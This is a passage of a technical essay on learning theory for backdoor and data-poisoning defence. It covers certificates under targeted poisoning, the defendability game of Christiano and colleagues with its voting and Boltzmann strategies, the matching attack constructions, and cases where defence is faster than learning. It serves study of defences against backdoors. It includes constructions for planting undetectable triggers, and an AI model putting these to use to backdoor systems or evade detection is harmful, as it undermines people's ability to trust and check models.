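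Balcan and colleagues work out what share of inputs a learner can still certify for linear separators, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. If the inputs are uniform over a nine-dimensional ball, the disagreement coefficient is at most π√9, or about 9.42. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned and a sampling error of 0.1 per cent, the radius is 2 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.021. The disagreement region then has probability at most 9.42 × 0.021, or about 0.198, so the learner can certify over 80 per cent of inputs.

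The bound weakens quickly as poisoning increases. At 5 per cent poisoning, the radius is 0.101 and the same calculation guarantees certificates on fewer than 5 per cent of inputs. The bound also depends heavily on the uniform distribution, because the star number of linear separators is infinite in two or more dimensions.

This figure describes inputs that the learner can certify whatever the attacker does. The learner can't compute that set directly because the target is unknown, but it can find a subset. A classifier within 2η of the target on the original data has an error of at most 3η on the corrupted data, since the attack adds at most η to its error. If all members of F with error up to 3η on the corrupted data agree on an input, that input is safe from every attack within the budget. An office could use this test before deployment to estimate how many returns would need to go to human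 auditors.

Balcan and colleagues also consider the case where no member of F fits even the clean data perfectly. An attacker can then make the learner certify a wrong answer, but only on inputs where every low-error member of F is also wrong.

### How much evidence a certificate takes

Some inputs are easier to certify than others. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the certificate coefficient of an input x, which is the smallest distance (strictly, the infimum) from the target to any member of F that gives a different answer on x. If f₆ is the target among the cut-off functions and D is uniform, the coefficient is 0.1 on grades 5 and 6 and 0.5 on grades 1 and 10.

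A small coefficient means that some rival classifier makes few mistakes, so the learner needs many examples to rule it out. For a finite class of |F| classifiers, Blum and colleagues show that 8 ln(|F|/δ) divided by the coefficient is a sufficient number of examples. With probability at least 1 - δ, every rival then makes more than half its expected minimum number of mistakes. For the 11 cut-off functions and a failure probability of 5 per cent, this is 432 examples for grade 5 or 6 and 87 for grade 1 or 10. In both cases, every rival makes at least 22 mistakes, so the certificate allows for up to 21 wrong labels.

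The office can also show someone why an answer is certain without handing over the whole training set. Blum and colleagues look for the smallest subset of the training examples that is enough to prove the answer. If the labels are correct and the classifiers are linear separators whose boundary passes through the origin, k examples are always enough in k dimensions, however large the training set is.

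The proof can be very long for point functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. To show that the target returns 1 on a given input without an example of that input, the learner must show that the target returns 0 on every other input. With N possible inputs, this takes N - 1 examples, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

### Classes too rich for unanimity

If F contains every possible labelling, two members can agree on all the training examples and still disagree on a new input. An agreement certificate is then impossible for any input not among the examples, even with no corruption. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by adding a measure of complexity. Their learner takes a test input and a number b, and outputs an answer that is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker corrupted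 at most b training examples and the target's complexity is below a stated limit.

For functions on a line, complexity can be measured by the number of times the output switches between + and -. Blum and Saless give a small dataset that a function needs at least seven switches to fit exactly. Their learner gives the following guarantees for one new point.

| Corrupted examples allowed for | Certified answer | Holds if the target has fewer switches than |
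|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 9 |
| 1 | + | 7 |
| 2 | + | 5 |
| 3 | + | 4 |
| 4 | + | 3 |
| 5 | + | 2 |
| 6 | none | – |
| 7 or 8 | - | 1 |

If no examples are corrupted, a function with seven switches can fit the data and label the new point +, but a function that fits the data and labels it - needs at least nine. Someone who considers nine or more switches implausible can therefore trust the +. Allowing more corrupted examples lets simpler functions fit, so the guarantee requires a stronger assumption about the target. When seven or eight corrupted examples are allowed, the certified label changes to -, because the function that always outputs - then fits well enough.

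Blum and Saless prove that no learner can do better. For a given complexity limit, a learner can certify exactly those inputs on which all functions within that limit that make at most b mistakes agree. They also show that this set can be large. Suppose the target has c switches, with some probability on either side of each. Then on the order of (b + 1)c/α clean examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to certify all but a fraction α of inputs with high probability. With that many examples, at least b + 1 fall in a narrow strip on each side of every switch. A rival with at most b mistakes must then switch near each of the same places, and if it is limited to c switches, it cannot switch anywhere else.

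The attacker can add training examples but can't remove or alter any, so a rival classifier that remains valid still makes at most b mistakes on the original examples, and the budget doesn't double. Adding examples can only rule out more rivals, so an attacker who wants to minimise the number of certified inputs does best by adding none.

Complexity can also depend on the test input. In another version, Blum and Saless allow any classifier but treat it as more complex the closer its boundary is to that input. A new return in the middle of a cluster of honest ones then gets a useful guarantee, because any classifier that labels it suspicious must have a boundary very close to it.

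The same idea works in the game if the office has reason to believe that the original was simple. It then needs to check only the simple members of F within ε of the received function, even if the received function is not simple. If they all give the same answer as the received function, that answer is safe. If they all give the opposite answer, the office has proof that somebody changed the answer. Both conclusions depend on the original being simple, and an office that bought its classifier from a stranger may have little reason to believe that it was.

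### Defence where no input has a certificate

An agreement certificate is enough to rule out tampering, but a class can be defendable even when no input has one. The point functions are an example when D is uniform over n-bit strings. For any original point function and any input, another point function disagrees with the original on that input, and any two point functions are 2/2ⁿ apart. Once ε reaches 2/2ⁿ, which is about two in a billion for 30-bit inputs, every input has an ε-valid alternative that disagrees with the original there, so no input has a certificate.

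From that point on, p = 1. A defender that requires certificates rejects every input and wins half the time, which is no better than guessing. A defender that rejects exactly when the received function outputs 1 loses only if the randomly drawn input is a, so it wins with probability 1 - 2⁻ⁿ.

When the received function returns 0 on an input, a single member of the class disagrees, which prevents a certificate because certification requires unanimity. But the disagreement matters only if that member was the original function. Since the attacker chose the original before the random draw of the trigger, this has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the defender can safely ignore it.

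Point functions have VC dimension 1 but star number 2ⁿ - 1. The star number determines how badly certificates can fail when the attacker chooses D, whereas Christiano and colleagues show that defendability depends on the VC dimension. Their defence for classes of small VC dimension takes a majority vote among predictions instead of requiring unanimity.

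## Detecting a changed answer when nearby classifiers disagree

If some nearby classifier gives a different answer on x', the defender has to judge whether that classifier is a plausible original. To do this, Christiano and colleagues' defender uses the received function f' to label fresh ordinary inputs, predicts the answer on x' from those labels, and rejects the pair if f' answers differently.

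Certificates can fail for intervals on a line, as they do for point functions. At ε = 0.001, an attacker can choose D and f so that a defender who requires certificates wins only half the time. At the same ε, a defender who predicts wins at least 97 per cent of games, whatever the attacker does.

How well the best defender can do depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d. Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues gives the highest achievable confidence, when computing time is unlimited, as

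max(1/2, 1 - Θ(dε)).

Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of dε once d is large. The 1/2 appears because a defender can always toss a coin. Defence is reliable only when ε is small compared with 1/d. The proof gives a defence that achieves this confidence and an attack against which no defence can improve on it by more than a constant factor in dε.

### Predicting one label from the others

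The defence uses a prediction strategy, an algorithm that takes random inputs labelled by an unknown member of F and predicts the label of one more random input. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) found a strategy that needs m - 1 labelled inputs and errs with probability at most d/m, for every D and every target in F.

The cut-off functions, which have VC dimension 1, show how this is possible. Suppose the office has 99 random returns with the original's answers and must guess the original's answer on one more random return. It guesses "clear" if the original cleared some return with the same or a higher grade, and "flag" otherwise. A guess of "clear" is always right, so the office is wrong only if the new return has a higher grade than any other return the original clears, and the original clears it too. At most one of the 100 returns fits, and the new return is equally likely to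 be any of them, so the probability of error is at most 1/100.

For a general class, we can list every way in which F can label the m inputs, including the new one, and link two labellings if they differ on exactly one input. The labels of the other m - 1 inputs then don't determine the remaining label, so the predictor has to choose between the two linked labellings. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that it can make these choices so that it rejects each labelling on at most d of its links. Whichever labelling is true, at most d of the m inputs would therefore lead to a wrong guess if they were the new input. Finding such a set of choices can take exponential time, but this doesn't matter for Theorem 4.1.

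### The voting procedure

Given f' and x', the defender proceeds as follows.

1. Let m be the smallest whole number greater than 1/(5ε). Draw m - 1 fresh inputs from D and label them with f'.
2. Predict the answer on x' from these labels.
3. Repeat both steps r times, with new inputs each time.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f'(x'), and accept otherwise.

ARC describes this as "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and ensembling means combining the answers of several models.

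For the point functions under a uniform D, the vote reduces to the simple rule that already worked for them. Almost every label in a sample is 0, so the predictor outputs 0 on x', and the defender rejects when f'(x') = 1.

Christiano and colleagues explain the general case in a similar way. When ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to pick a "strange" member of F, whose answer on the trigger doesn't fit its answers on other inputs. The defender can use ordinary inputs to learn a more normal function that is still close to the received one.

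### How a vote can go wrong

Suppose the defender has a tampered pair (f*, x*) and wants to predict f(x*). It has only labels from f*, so a sample may be contaminated, meaning that it includes an input on which f and f* disagree. They disagree on each sampled input with probability at most ε, so a sample of m - 1 inputs is contaminated with probability at most (m - 1)ε, which is at most 1/5. The proof counts every prediction from a contaminated sample as wrong, although some will be right.

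A prediction can also be a bad guess, meaning it would be wrong even if every label in the sample came from f. For a random trigger, the probability of a bad guess is at most d/m.

A larger sample is more likely to be contaminated but less likely to produce a bad guess. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 inputs, at most 20 per cent of samples are contaminated, and bad guesses have probability at most 0.5 per cent. Samples of 2,000 inputs would hardly ever be contaminated, but the bound on bad guesses would rise to 50 per cent. With ten million inputs per sample, bad guesses would be very rare, but if altered inputs had the maximum allowed probability of ε, practically every sample would include one. A suitable m has to be much larger than d and smaller than 1/ε, which is possible only if dε is small.

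Voting reduces the harm from contamination. The samples are independent and each is contaminated with probability at most 1/5, so with enough votes the contaminated share almost never reaches 1/4.

Voting doesn't help against bad guesses, because they can all occur on the same trigger. For example, a return just below the original's cut-off may mislead the predictor on nearly every sample. The order of moves protects the defender instead, because the attacker fixes f before x* is drawn at random. Whether a prediction is a bad guess depends on f, x* and the sampled inputs, but not on f*, so the trigger is no more likely to be a hard input than any other draw from D. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick a hard input every time, and the majority would be wrong however many votes the defender took.

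### Adding up the losses

On a tampered pair, the majority can be wrong only if at least a quarter of the votes come from contaminated samples or at least a quarter are bad guesses. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent trials is to be far from its expected value, bounds the probability of the first case by exp(-r/200). If the expected share of bad guesses is at most d/m, then by Markov's inequality the share reaches a quarter with probability at most 4d/m.

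On a clean pair, all the labels come from f, so no sample is contaminated. The defender loses only if more than half of the predictions are bad guesses. The probability of this is at most 2d/m, by the same inequality.

Clean and tampered pairs are equally likely, so the defender's overall probability of losing is at most the average of 2d/m and 4d/m, which is 3d/m, plus half of exp(-r/200). Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is less than 15dε. With enough votes, the exponential term is small enough that the defender wins with probability at least 1 - 15dε. In the example with d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this lower bound is 98.5 per cent. With 2,000 votes the exponential term is below 0.005 per cent, but the defender needs 400 million labelled inputs.

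If we make a single prediction instead of taking a vote over repeated ones, the bound on the loss is d/m + mε/2. The best choice of m makes this √(2dε), which is about 4.5 per cent in the example, compared with 1.5 per cent for the vote. The ratio between the two bounds grows as ε gets smaller. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the bound is 0.45 per cent for a single prediction and 0.015 per cent for the vote.

### Why no defender can do much better

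The attack uses a set S of d inputs that F shatters. For each labelling of S, the attacker fixes in advance one member of F that produces it. It picks one input s in S to be common and gives each of the other d - 1 inputs probability ε, leaving the rest of the probability to s. (If (d - 1)ε is more than 1, each of the others gets 1/(d - 1) and s gets nothing.)

The attacker then draws f at random from the fixed functions that return 0 on s. If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, f* is the fixed function with the same labelling as f except on the trigger. The two functions differ with probability at most ε, so f* is a valid alternative. If the trigger is s, the attacker gives up and leaves f unchanged.

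Whether or not the attacker made a swap, the defender sees a random labelling and an independent input. The full description of the function is no help, because the attacker assigned one function to each labelling beforehand and so the description reveals nothing beyond the labelling. The defender should accept whenever the input is s, and on the rare inputs it can only guess. Their total probability is (d - 1)ε, up to a maximum of 1, so it wins with probability at most

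max(1/2, 1 - (d - 1)ε/2).

The attacker can choose a particular f instead of a random one, because if a defender's strategy wins at most this often on average over f, there is some f against which it wins at most this often. The earlier calculation with all 1,024 labellings of ten inputs, which limited the defender to 77.5 per cent at ε = 0.05, is the case d = 10.

For d = 1, the ceiling is 1, so it excludes nothing. This is right for some classes, such as a class of two opposite classifiers. That class has VC dimension 1, and its members disagree everywhere, so the attacker has no valid alternative at any ε below 1.

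### A class of VC dimension 1,000

The table shows both bounds for d = 1,000.

| ε | Confidence the vote guarantees | Ceiling for every defender |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.985 | 0.9995 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | no better than 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻³ | no better than 0.5 | 0.5005 |

At ε = 10⁻³, which is 1/d, the attacker can separately flip the classifier's answer on almost any input in the shattered set, and no defender does noticeably better than random guessing. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a defender can win nearly every game.

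In between, the bounds leave a wide gap. The guarantee drops to one half at ε = 1/(30d), about 0.000033, but the ceiling stays above one half until ε is about 0.001. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the best achievable confidence could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95, depending on the class. The guarantee is vacuous at this ε because of how the proof counts errors, and a defender who uses the vote may still do well.

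Part of the gap comes from the use of round numbers in the proof. If the defender uses slightly larger samples, so that up to a quarter of them may be contaminated, and takes enough votes, the same argument gives a loss bound of about 12dε instead of 15dε. Some classes also allow much better defences. For the cut-off functions, a defender who accepts everything loses at most a fraction ε of games, while the general guarantee for d = 1 allows a loss of 15ε.

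### The origin of the vote in data poisoning

The voting method comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), which studies an attacker who sees the learner's training set and one random test input, then replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner err on that input. The learner doesn't know which input the attacker is targeting. As in the game, a target function from F is fixed before the test input is drawn, and the attacker adapts its changes to that input.

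Their learner divides the training set into about 7ηn groups, where n is the number of examples, trains one classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are a million examples, the attacker can replace 100 of them (η = 0.0001), and F has VC dimension 10. The learner forms 700 groups of about 1,429 examples each. Each example belongs to only one group, so the attacker can affect at most 100 groups, or one in seven.

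The vote can go wrong only if many classifiers trained on untouched groups also err. Without an attack, a classifier trained on one group by the method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth errs on a random test input with probability at most 7ηd, which is 0.7 per cent here. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the classifiers err on the same input is at most 42ηd, or 4.2 per cent. If fewer than a sixth err without the attack, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong after it, so the majority is right.

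Hanneke and colleagues also construct a distribution on which every learner errs with probability at least ηd/32, as long as that figure is below 1 per cent. They use a shattered set in which all inputs but one have probability η/2. Each of these inputs appears about ηn/2 times in the training set, so the attacker can usually relabel every copy without exceeding its limit on changes. The remaining examples then contain no information about the input's correct label.

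The optimal error is therefore Θ(dη), just as the optimal loss in the game is Θ(dε). The two constants, 42 and 1/32, differ by a factor of more than 1,300, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open how far this gap can be narrowed.

Christiano and colleagues could not apply the result directly, because their attacker replaces the whole function and there may be no training set to divide. Their defender instead creates new training sets by labelling fresh inputs with the received function. The attacker in the poisoning problem can spoil at most a fixed number of groups, but in the game chance determines how many samples include altered inputs, so the proof needs Hoeffding's inequality and a large number of votes.

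Dividing the examples into groups also lets the learner calculate from the votes how stable an answer is. If 600 of the 700 classifiers vote one way and 100 the other, an attacker has to change at least 250 votes to overturn the majority, and so at least 250 examples. This is the weaker kind of guarantee, which doesn't show that the answer is correct.

The majority vote may not be a member of F. This doesn't matter for a defender in the game, which needs only one predicted answer, but it may matter to someone who wants to replace the received classifier with another member of F. For flat boundaries in k dimensions, Hanneke and colleagues give a learner that always returns a member of F, but its error bound grows with k³η, while the vote's grows with kη.

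### Drawing a nearby classifier at random

An appendix to the paper by Christiano and colleagues describes a defence that doesn't learn from samples at all. The defender chooses a probability distribution P over the members of F in advance, called the prior. After receiving f', it draws one classifier h from F with probability proportional to

P(h) exp(-m|h - f'|),

and accepts if h(x') = f'(x'). Classifiers close to f' are the most likely draws, but the defender doesn't rely on f' itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to squinting at the neighbourhood of f'. They call the method the Boltzmann strategy, after the distribution in physics that has the same exponential form.

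A classifier at distance |h - f'| agrees with f' on m random inputs with probability (1 - |h - f'|)ᵐ, which is close to exp(-m|h - f'|) for small distances. A larger m therefore concentrates the draws around f', much as a larger sample would, although m is not a number of samples here.

In the example with ten equally common inputs and 11 cut-off functions, suppose the office receives f₆, uses a uniform prior, and sets m = 10. Moving the cut-off one step adds 0.1 to the distance, which divides the weight by e, or about 2.72. The weights are 1 for f₆, 0.37 for f₅ and f₇, 0.14 for f₄ and f₈, and so on, and the weights of all 11 functions add up to 2.16. On input 5, f₆ answers 0, while f₁ to f₅ answer 1 and have a combined weight of 0.58. The office therefore rejects input 5 with probability 0.58/2.16, or about 27 per cent. On input 2, only f₁ and f₂ disagree with f₆, so the probability is about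 1 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of m. Inputs 6 to 10 mirror inputs 5 to 1. The last column gives the chance of catching an attacker who replaced f₆ with f₅ to change the answer on input 5.

| m | Input 5 | Input 4 | Input 3 | Input 2 | Input 1 | Average rejection when f₆ is clean | Catches f₅ on input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 24% | 15% | 7% | 25% | 51% |
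| 10 | 27% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 8% | 27% |
| 50 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

No value of m works well here, because a single step is already a distance of 0.1. If m is small, the office draws classifiers far from f₆ and rejects many honest returns, but if m is large, it almost always draws the received function itself, which agrees with its own answer, so it misses the attack. At ε = 0.1 and m = 10, the office wins 88.5 per cent of games in which f₆ is the original, slightly fewer than the 90 per cent it would win by accepting everything.

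The strategy does much better on the point functions. With 1,024 equally common inputs, any two point functions are 2/1,024 apart. Under a uniform prior with m = 10, the received function therefore has weight 1 and each of the other 1,023 has weight 0.98. If the attacker handed over the point function at x*, the defender draws a different one 99.9 per cent of the time, and it outputs 0 on x*. On a clean pair, the drawn and received functions nearly always both output 0. The defender wins about 99.8 per cent of games. But if m were 10,000, each of the others would have a weight of about three in a billion, and the defender would almost always draw the backdoored function and accept.

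### How the bound depends on m

The strategy gives the right verdict whenever h(x') = f(x'), because f'(x') = f(x') exactly when the pair is clean. We therefore need to bound the probability that h(x') ≠ f(x').

Suppose first that the defender could centre its draws of a classifier h on f. The attacker fixed f before the random trigger x* was drawn, so the probability that h and f disagree on x* is E|h - f|, the average distance of h from f.

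The defender has to centre its draws on f', which is within ε of f. By the triangle inequality, moving the centre from f to f' changes the distance to any h by at most ε, and therefore changes its weight by a factor of at most exp(mε). The total of all the weights, by which the defender divides to get probabilities, also changes by a factor of at most exp(mε). The probability of drawing any given h thus changes by a factor of at most exp(2mε). This holds on every input, including a trigger for which the attacker tailored f*, so the defender loses with probability at most

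exp(2mε) E|h - f|,

where E still refers to draws centred on f. A larger m reduces the average distance but makes the exponential factor worse. For the point functions with m = 10, the bound is 0.203 per cent, and the actual loss against the best attack is 0.196 per cent.

A natural choice is m = 1/ε, which fixes the exponential factor at e², or about 7.4. For a class of VC dimension d and a suitable prior, the average distance is at most of order (d/m) ln(m/d). With ε no larger than 1/(2d), the defender then wins with probability at least

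1 - O(dε ln(1/(dε))),

where O hides a constant factor. The bound is weaker than the one for voting by the factor ln(1/(dε)), which is about 7 when d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

In a few places after the main lemma, the appendix has exp(mε) where the derivation gives exp(2mε). An introductory remark also has m/d where it should have d/m. Neither error affects the final result, because at m = 1/ε both exponential factors are constants.

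### The prior and the logarithm

The logarithm arises from the number of rivals to f. On m inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (m/d)ᵈ different labellings. If the prior gives each labelling about the same probability, f's labelling starts with a probability of roughly (d/m)ᵈ, and the exponential weights have to make up for that low starting probability. Christiano and colleagues attribute the extra factor to the fact that an example contradicting a rival only makes it less likely here, as if the examples contained some noise, whereas in the prediction strategy one clean example eliminates it.

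They also show that their analysis cannot avoid it, using a class with very many members, all roughly the same small distance apart. Whatever the prior, some member starts with such a small share that only a large m can raise its share above the others'. This limits what anyone can prove with the bound exp(2mε) E|h - f|, but doesn't settle whether the strategy itself sometimes does better.

A uniform prior over F is good enough if the original is a random member of F, but it can fail against an attacker who chooses f. Suppose F contains 1,000 near-copies of one classifier at distance 0.1 from f. At m = 10 each copy has weight 0.37, so together they outweigh f by 368 to 1, and the defender nearly always draws one of them instead of f.

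One prior that works for every f avoids this double counting. To draw from it, the defender samples m inputs from D, lists every way F can label them, picks one of these labellings uniformly at random, and takes any member of F that fits it. Near-copies usually share a labelling, so together they count roughly once.

The defender can also test how well the strategy suits the function it has received, f', by measuring the average distance between f' and classifiers drawn around it. By the same triangle-inequality argument, the loss for any original within ε of f' is at most exp(4mε) times the sum of this average and ε. If ε = 10⁻⁵, m = 1,000 and the average distance is 0.002, the loss is at most 0.21 per cent, even if the worst-case bound for the class is much larger.

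Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising than voting for catching real backdoors. It needs only one draw, while voting requires learning the function again many times. They also hope that it might reveal odd behaviour in the original function itself, because the draws are not very sensitive to small changes in the function at their centre. With the point functions, for example, the defender rejects the one input on which a clean f returns 1. This counts as a mistake in the game, but an office that distrusts the supplier of f may want to know about that input.

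### When no classifier in the class is perfect

Everything so far assumes that some member of F gives exactly the right labels. Learning theorists also study the agnostic case, in which even the best member of F makes mistakes. They judge a learner in this case by its excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best member. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimal excess error against an attacker who can replace a fraction η of the examples is of order √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors.

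The error can be much larger when the class contains no perfect classifier. If dη is 0.0001, the optimal error with a perfect classifier in the class is of order 0.0001, while the optimal excess error without one can be of order 0.01.

Chornomaz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coin toss. There is only one possible input, its label is the result of a toss, and the learner sees 10,000 earlier tosses. If the coin is fair, the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows the next result and can change slightly more than 1 per cent of the earlier tosses can therefore nearly always make the majority show the opposite result. A learner that follows the majority is wrong more than 95 per cent of the time, while random guessing is wrong only half the time. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that every deterministic learner has a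 weakness of this kind.

For the coin, the learner can fix the problem by following the majority of 100 tosses picked at random. The attacker will have changed only about one of them, which seldom affects the result. But this doesn't work for every class, because a learner trained on a small sample may change its answer completely when one example changes.

The solution of Chornomaz and colleagues closely resembles the Boltzmann strategy. For a finite list of N classifiers, the learner draws one with probability proportional to exp(-tL), where L is the fraction of training examples the classifier gets wrong and t corresponds to m. Replacing a fraction η of the examples changes each L by at most η, so it changes each probability by a factor of at most exp(2tη). The calculation is the same as in the game, except that training error replaces distance from f'.

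The two settings differ in how large t can be. In the game, the average distance from f is small enough that multiplying it by e² does little harm, so the defender can set m = 1/ε. In the agnostic case, the best classifier may be wrong on 10 per cent of examples, and a bound of e² times 10 per cent is useless, so the learner has to choose t well below 1/η to keep the factor close to 1. The random draw then adds at most (ln N)/t to the error, and the attacker adds at most 4tη. Balancing these two terms gives an excess error of order √(η ln N).

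A class of VC dimension d may have too many members for this bound to be useful, so the learner first picks a short list of classifiers that contains a good approximation to every member of the class. It builds the list from half of the training set, a random sample of about √(d/η)/2 examples, which is small enough that it probably contains no poisoned example. It then uses the other half to weight the classifiers on the list.

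Even knowing the learner's random choices in advance gives the attacker no advantage. Chornomaz and colleagues show this by having the learner compute the probability that its random draw would give the answer 1 and compare it with a random number between 0 and 1. Small changes to the data move that probability only slightly, so they rarely move it past the random number.

In the game, f is a member of F by definition, so the smaller loss of order dε applies. The vote can also work when f is slightly outside F, within τ of some member g. The defender can treat every input on which the received function differs from g as altered, which means replacing ε with ε + τ when it chooses the sample size. The earlier argument then gives a loss of at most 20d(ε + τ) + τ, provided the defender takes enough votes. With d = 1,000 and both distances equal to 10⁻⁶, the defender wins about 96 per cent of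 games.

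## Defending within a limited computing budget

A defender using the voting procedure can win nearly every game when ε is small compared with 1/d, but the procedure's predictor may take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study defenders limited to polynomial time. They call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 - δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

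The bound on ε rules out attacks that no amount of computing could stop. The attack on a shattered set makes every defender lose at least a fraction (d - 1)ε/2 of games, so a loss of at most δ requires ε ≤ 2δ/(d - 1). With d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, ε can be at most about 0.00002. In most classes of interest d grows with n, so no fixed ε is small enough for every n.

An inverse-polynomial ε is small enough, though. If every member of F can be described in R bits, then F has at most 2ᴿ members and can't shatter more than R inputs, so d ≤ R. The vote then wins with probability at least 1 - δ whenever ε ≤ δ/(15R). Christiano and colleagues assume that R is polynomial in n. If such a class is not efficiently defendable, the only reason is a lack of computing time.

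The defender's running time must not grow as ε shrinks. An attacker can change the answer on a single input out of 2ⁿ, and a defender who needed 1/ε samples would then need 2ⁿ of them.

### From an efficient learner to an efficient defence

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the learner on inputs labelled by the received function f', evaluates the resulting hypothesis on x', and counts the prediction as one vote. It sets the learner's error and failure probability to δ/12 each, so when the labels are correct, the prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/6.

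Suppose the learner needs q examples, where q is polynomial in n and 1/δ. If ε is at most 1/(5q), each training set has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered input, as in the original vote. Slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes then bring the total loss below δ.

For the rectangles that define a "medium build", with δ = 0.1, the learner of Blumer and colleagues needs 2,964 examples to bring both its error and its failure probability down to 1/120. The defender takes 461 votes, which requires about 1.4 million inputs labelled by the received function. It wins at least 90 per cent of games if ε is below 0.000067. With unlimited time, the guarantee for d = 4 gives the same confidence for ε up to about 0.0017, so the fast defence needs a limit on the attacker about 25 times stricter.

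### A class that is easy to defend but hard to learn

Christiano and colleagues show that the converse fails in the random oracle model, where every program can look up bits in a shared table that assigns a random bit to every string. Their counterexample is a class with one function for each n-bit key. On input x, the function returns the table's bit for the key followed by x, so the outputs of all the functions are independent random bits.

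Two such functions disagree on about half of all inputs. For n = 10, there are 1,024 functions and 523,776 pairs of them, and the chance that at least one pair disagrees on at most 40 per cent of inputs is below one in a thousand. If no pair is that close and D is uniform, no function has an ε-valid alternative for any ε up to 0.4, so a defender who accepts everything never loses.

The attacker could instead choose D after looking at the functions, for example by picking two of them and concentrating D on inputs where they agree. But if those two functions are within ε of each other, the triggers on which they disagree have total probability at most ε. To win often, the attacker needs many more functions close to the original.

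The star number limits how many it can find. For a particular original, t alternatives and t inputs to form a star set, t² random bits must all come out right, which has probability 2 to the power -t². There are at most 2 to the power n + 2nt ways to choose these functions and inputs. For n = 30, a star set of more than 60 inputs therefore exists with probability below one in two billion. If there is none, always accepting loses at most a fraction 30ε of games, whatever D is. (The proof by Christiano and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion, but its calculation treats D as fixed before the draw of the random bits.)

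Learning the class is hard because a learner who hasn't found the key can't use a function's outputs on some inputs to predict its outputs on others. When n = 30, a sample of 60 labelled inputs almost certainly fits only one key, but the learner may have to try about a billion keys to find it. Each extra bit in the key doubles that number.

We can replace the oracle with one random table fixed in advance, but for n = 30 the table would hold 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144 petabytes. No polynomial-time program could store such a table as n grows. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table. A pseudorandom function is a fast program with a short key, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish its outputs from random bits. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs.

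The obstacle to proving this statement, Conjecture 5.4, is that two keys of a pseudorandom function may give almost the same function. For example, we could extend the key with a random location at which the function flips its answer. Someone without the key would practically never find that location, so the function would still look random, but two keys that differ only in the location would give functions that differ on only two inputs.

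### Alternatives that exist but are easy to spot

In the class of random functions, the attacker has no valid move when D is uniform. Christiano and colleagues therefore construct a variant in which the attacker always has one. In this variant, each function's description contains a random function from the old class, one special input, and the output for that input.

For any trigger, the attacker can keep the random function, make the trigger the special input, and prescribe the opposite answer there. The new function differs from the original on at most two inputs, the trigger and the original's special input, so it is ε-valid under a uniform D whenever ε ≥ 2/2ⁿ.

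The defender reads the special input from the description and rejects if x' equals that input. This wrongly rejects a clean pair only if a random input is the special one, which for n = 30 has a chance of about one in a billion. If the attacker chooses a D that makes the special input common, the defender can detect this from samples and accept, as with the point functions. The class is still hard to learn, so this defence is faster than any learner.

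### The depth of a leaf in a decision tree

Decision trees are a more natural class for which defence is faster than learning. To evaluate one, we start at the root, test one bit of the input at each node, go left or right depending on its value, and output the 0 or 1 on the leaf we reach. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. The defence works in the easier version of the game, where D is always uniform.

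Suppose every tree in F has at most 100 leaves, δ is 0.1 and ε is below 10⁻⁶. The defender follows x' through the received tree, counts the different bits tested along the way, and rejects if there are 10 or more. In general, for trees with at most s leaves and ε below δ²/s², the defender rejects if the count is at least log₂(s/δ).

A random input seldom reaches a leaf at depth 10 or more in a tree fixed beforehand. Each such leaf receives at most one input in 1,024, and there are at most 100 of them, so together they receive at most 9.8 per cent of inputs. This bounds the defender's loss on clean pairs.

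Two trees that disagree on the trigger cannot both reach shallow leaves there. If each path tested at most 9 bits, together they would test at most 18. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits would follow the same two paths and get the same conflicting answers. The trees would therefore disagree on at least 2⁻¹⁸ of all inputs, or 3.8 in a million, which exceeds ε. To keep the distance below one in a million, the two depths must add up to at least 20.

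If the trigger reaches depth 10 or less in the original, it must therefore reach depth 10 or more in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects. The attacker can avoid rejection only if the trigger reaches depth 11 or more in the original. The original was fixed before the random trigger was chosen, so this happens with probability at most 100/2,048, or 4.9 per cent. Averaged over clean and tampered pairs, the defender's win rate is at least 92.6 per cent.

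The depth check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no samples. Learning algorithms for trees generally need at least linearly many labelled inputs. When they wrote the paper, Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time learner for polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. There is a learner that chooses its own inputs, and a defender could run it by using the received tree to label them, but this would be much slower than the depth check.

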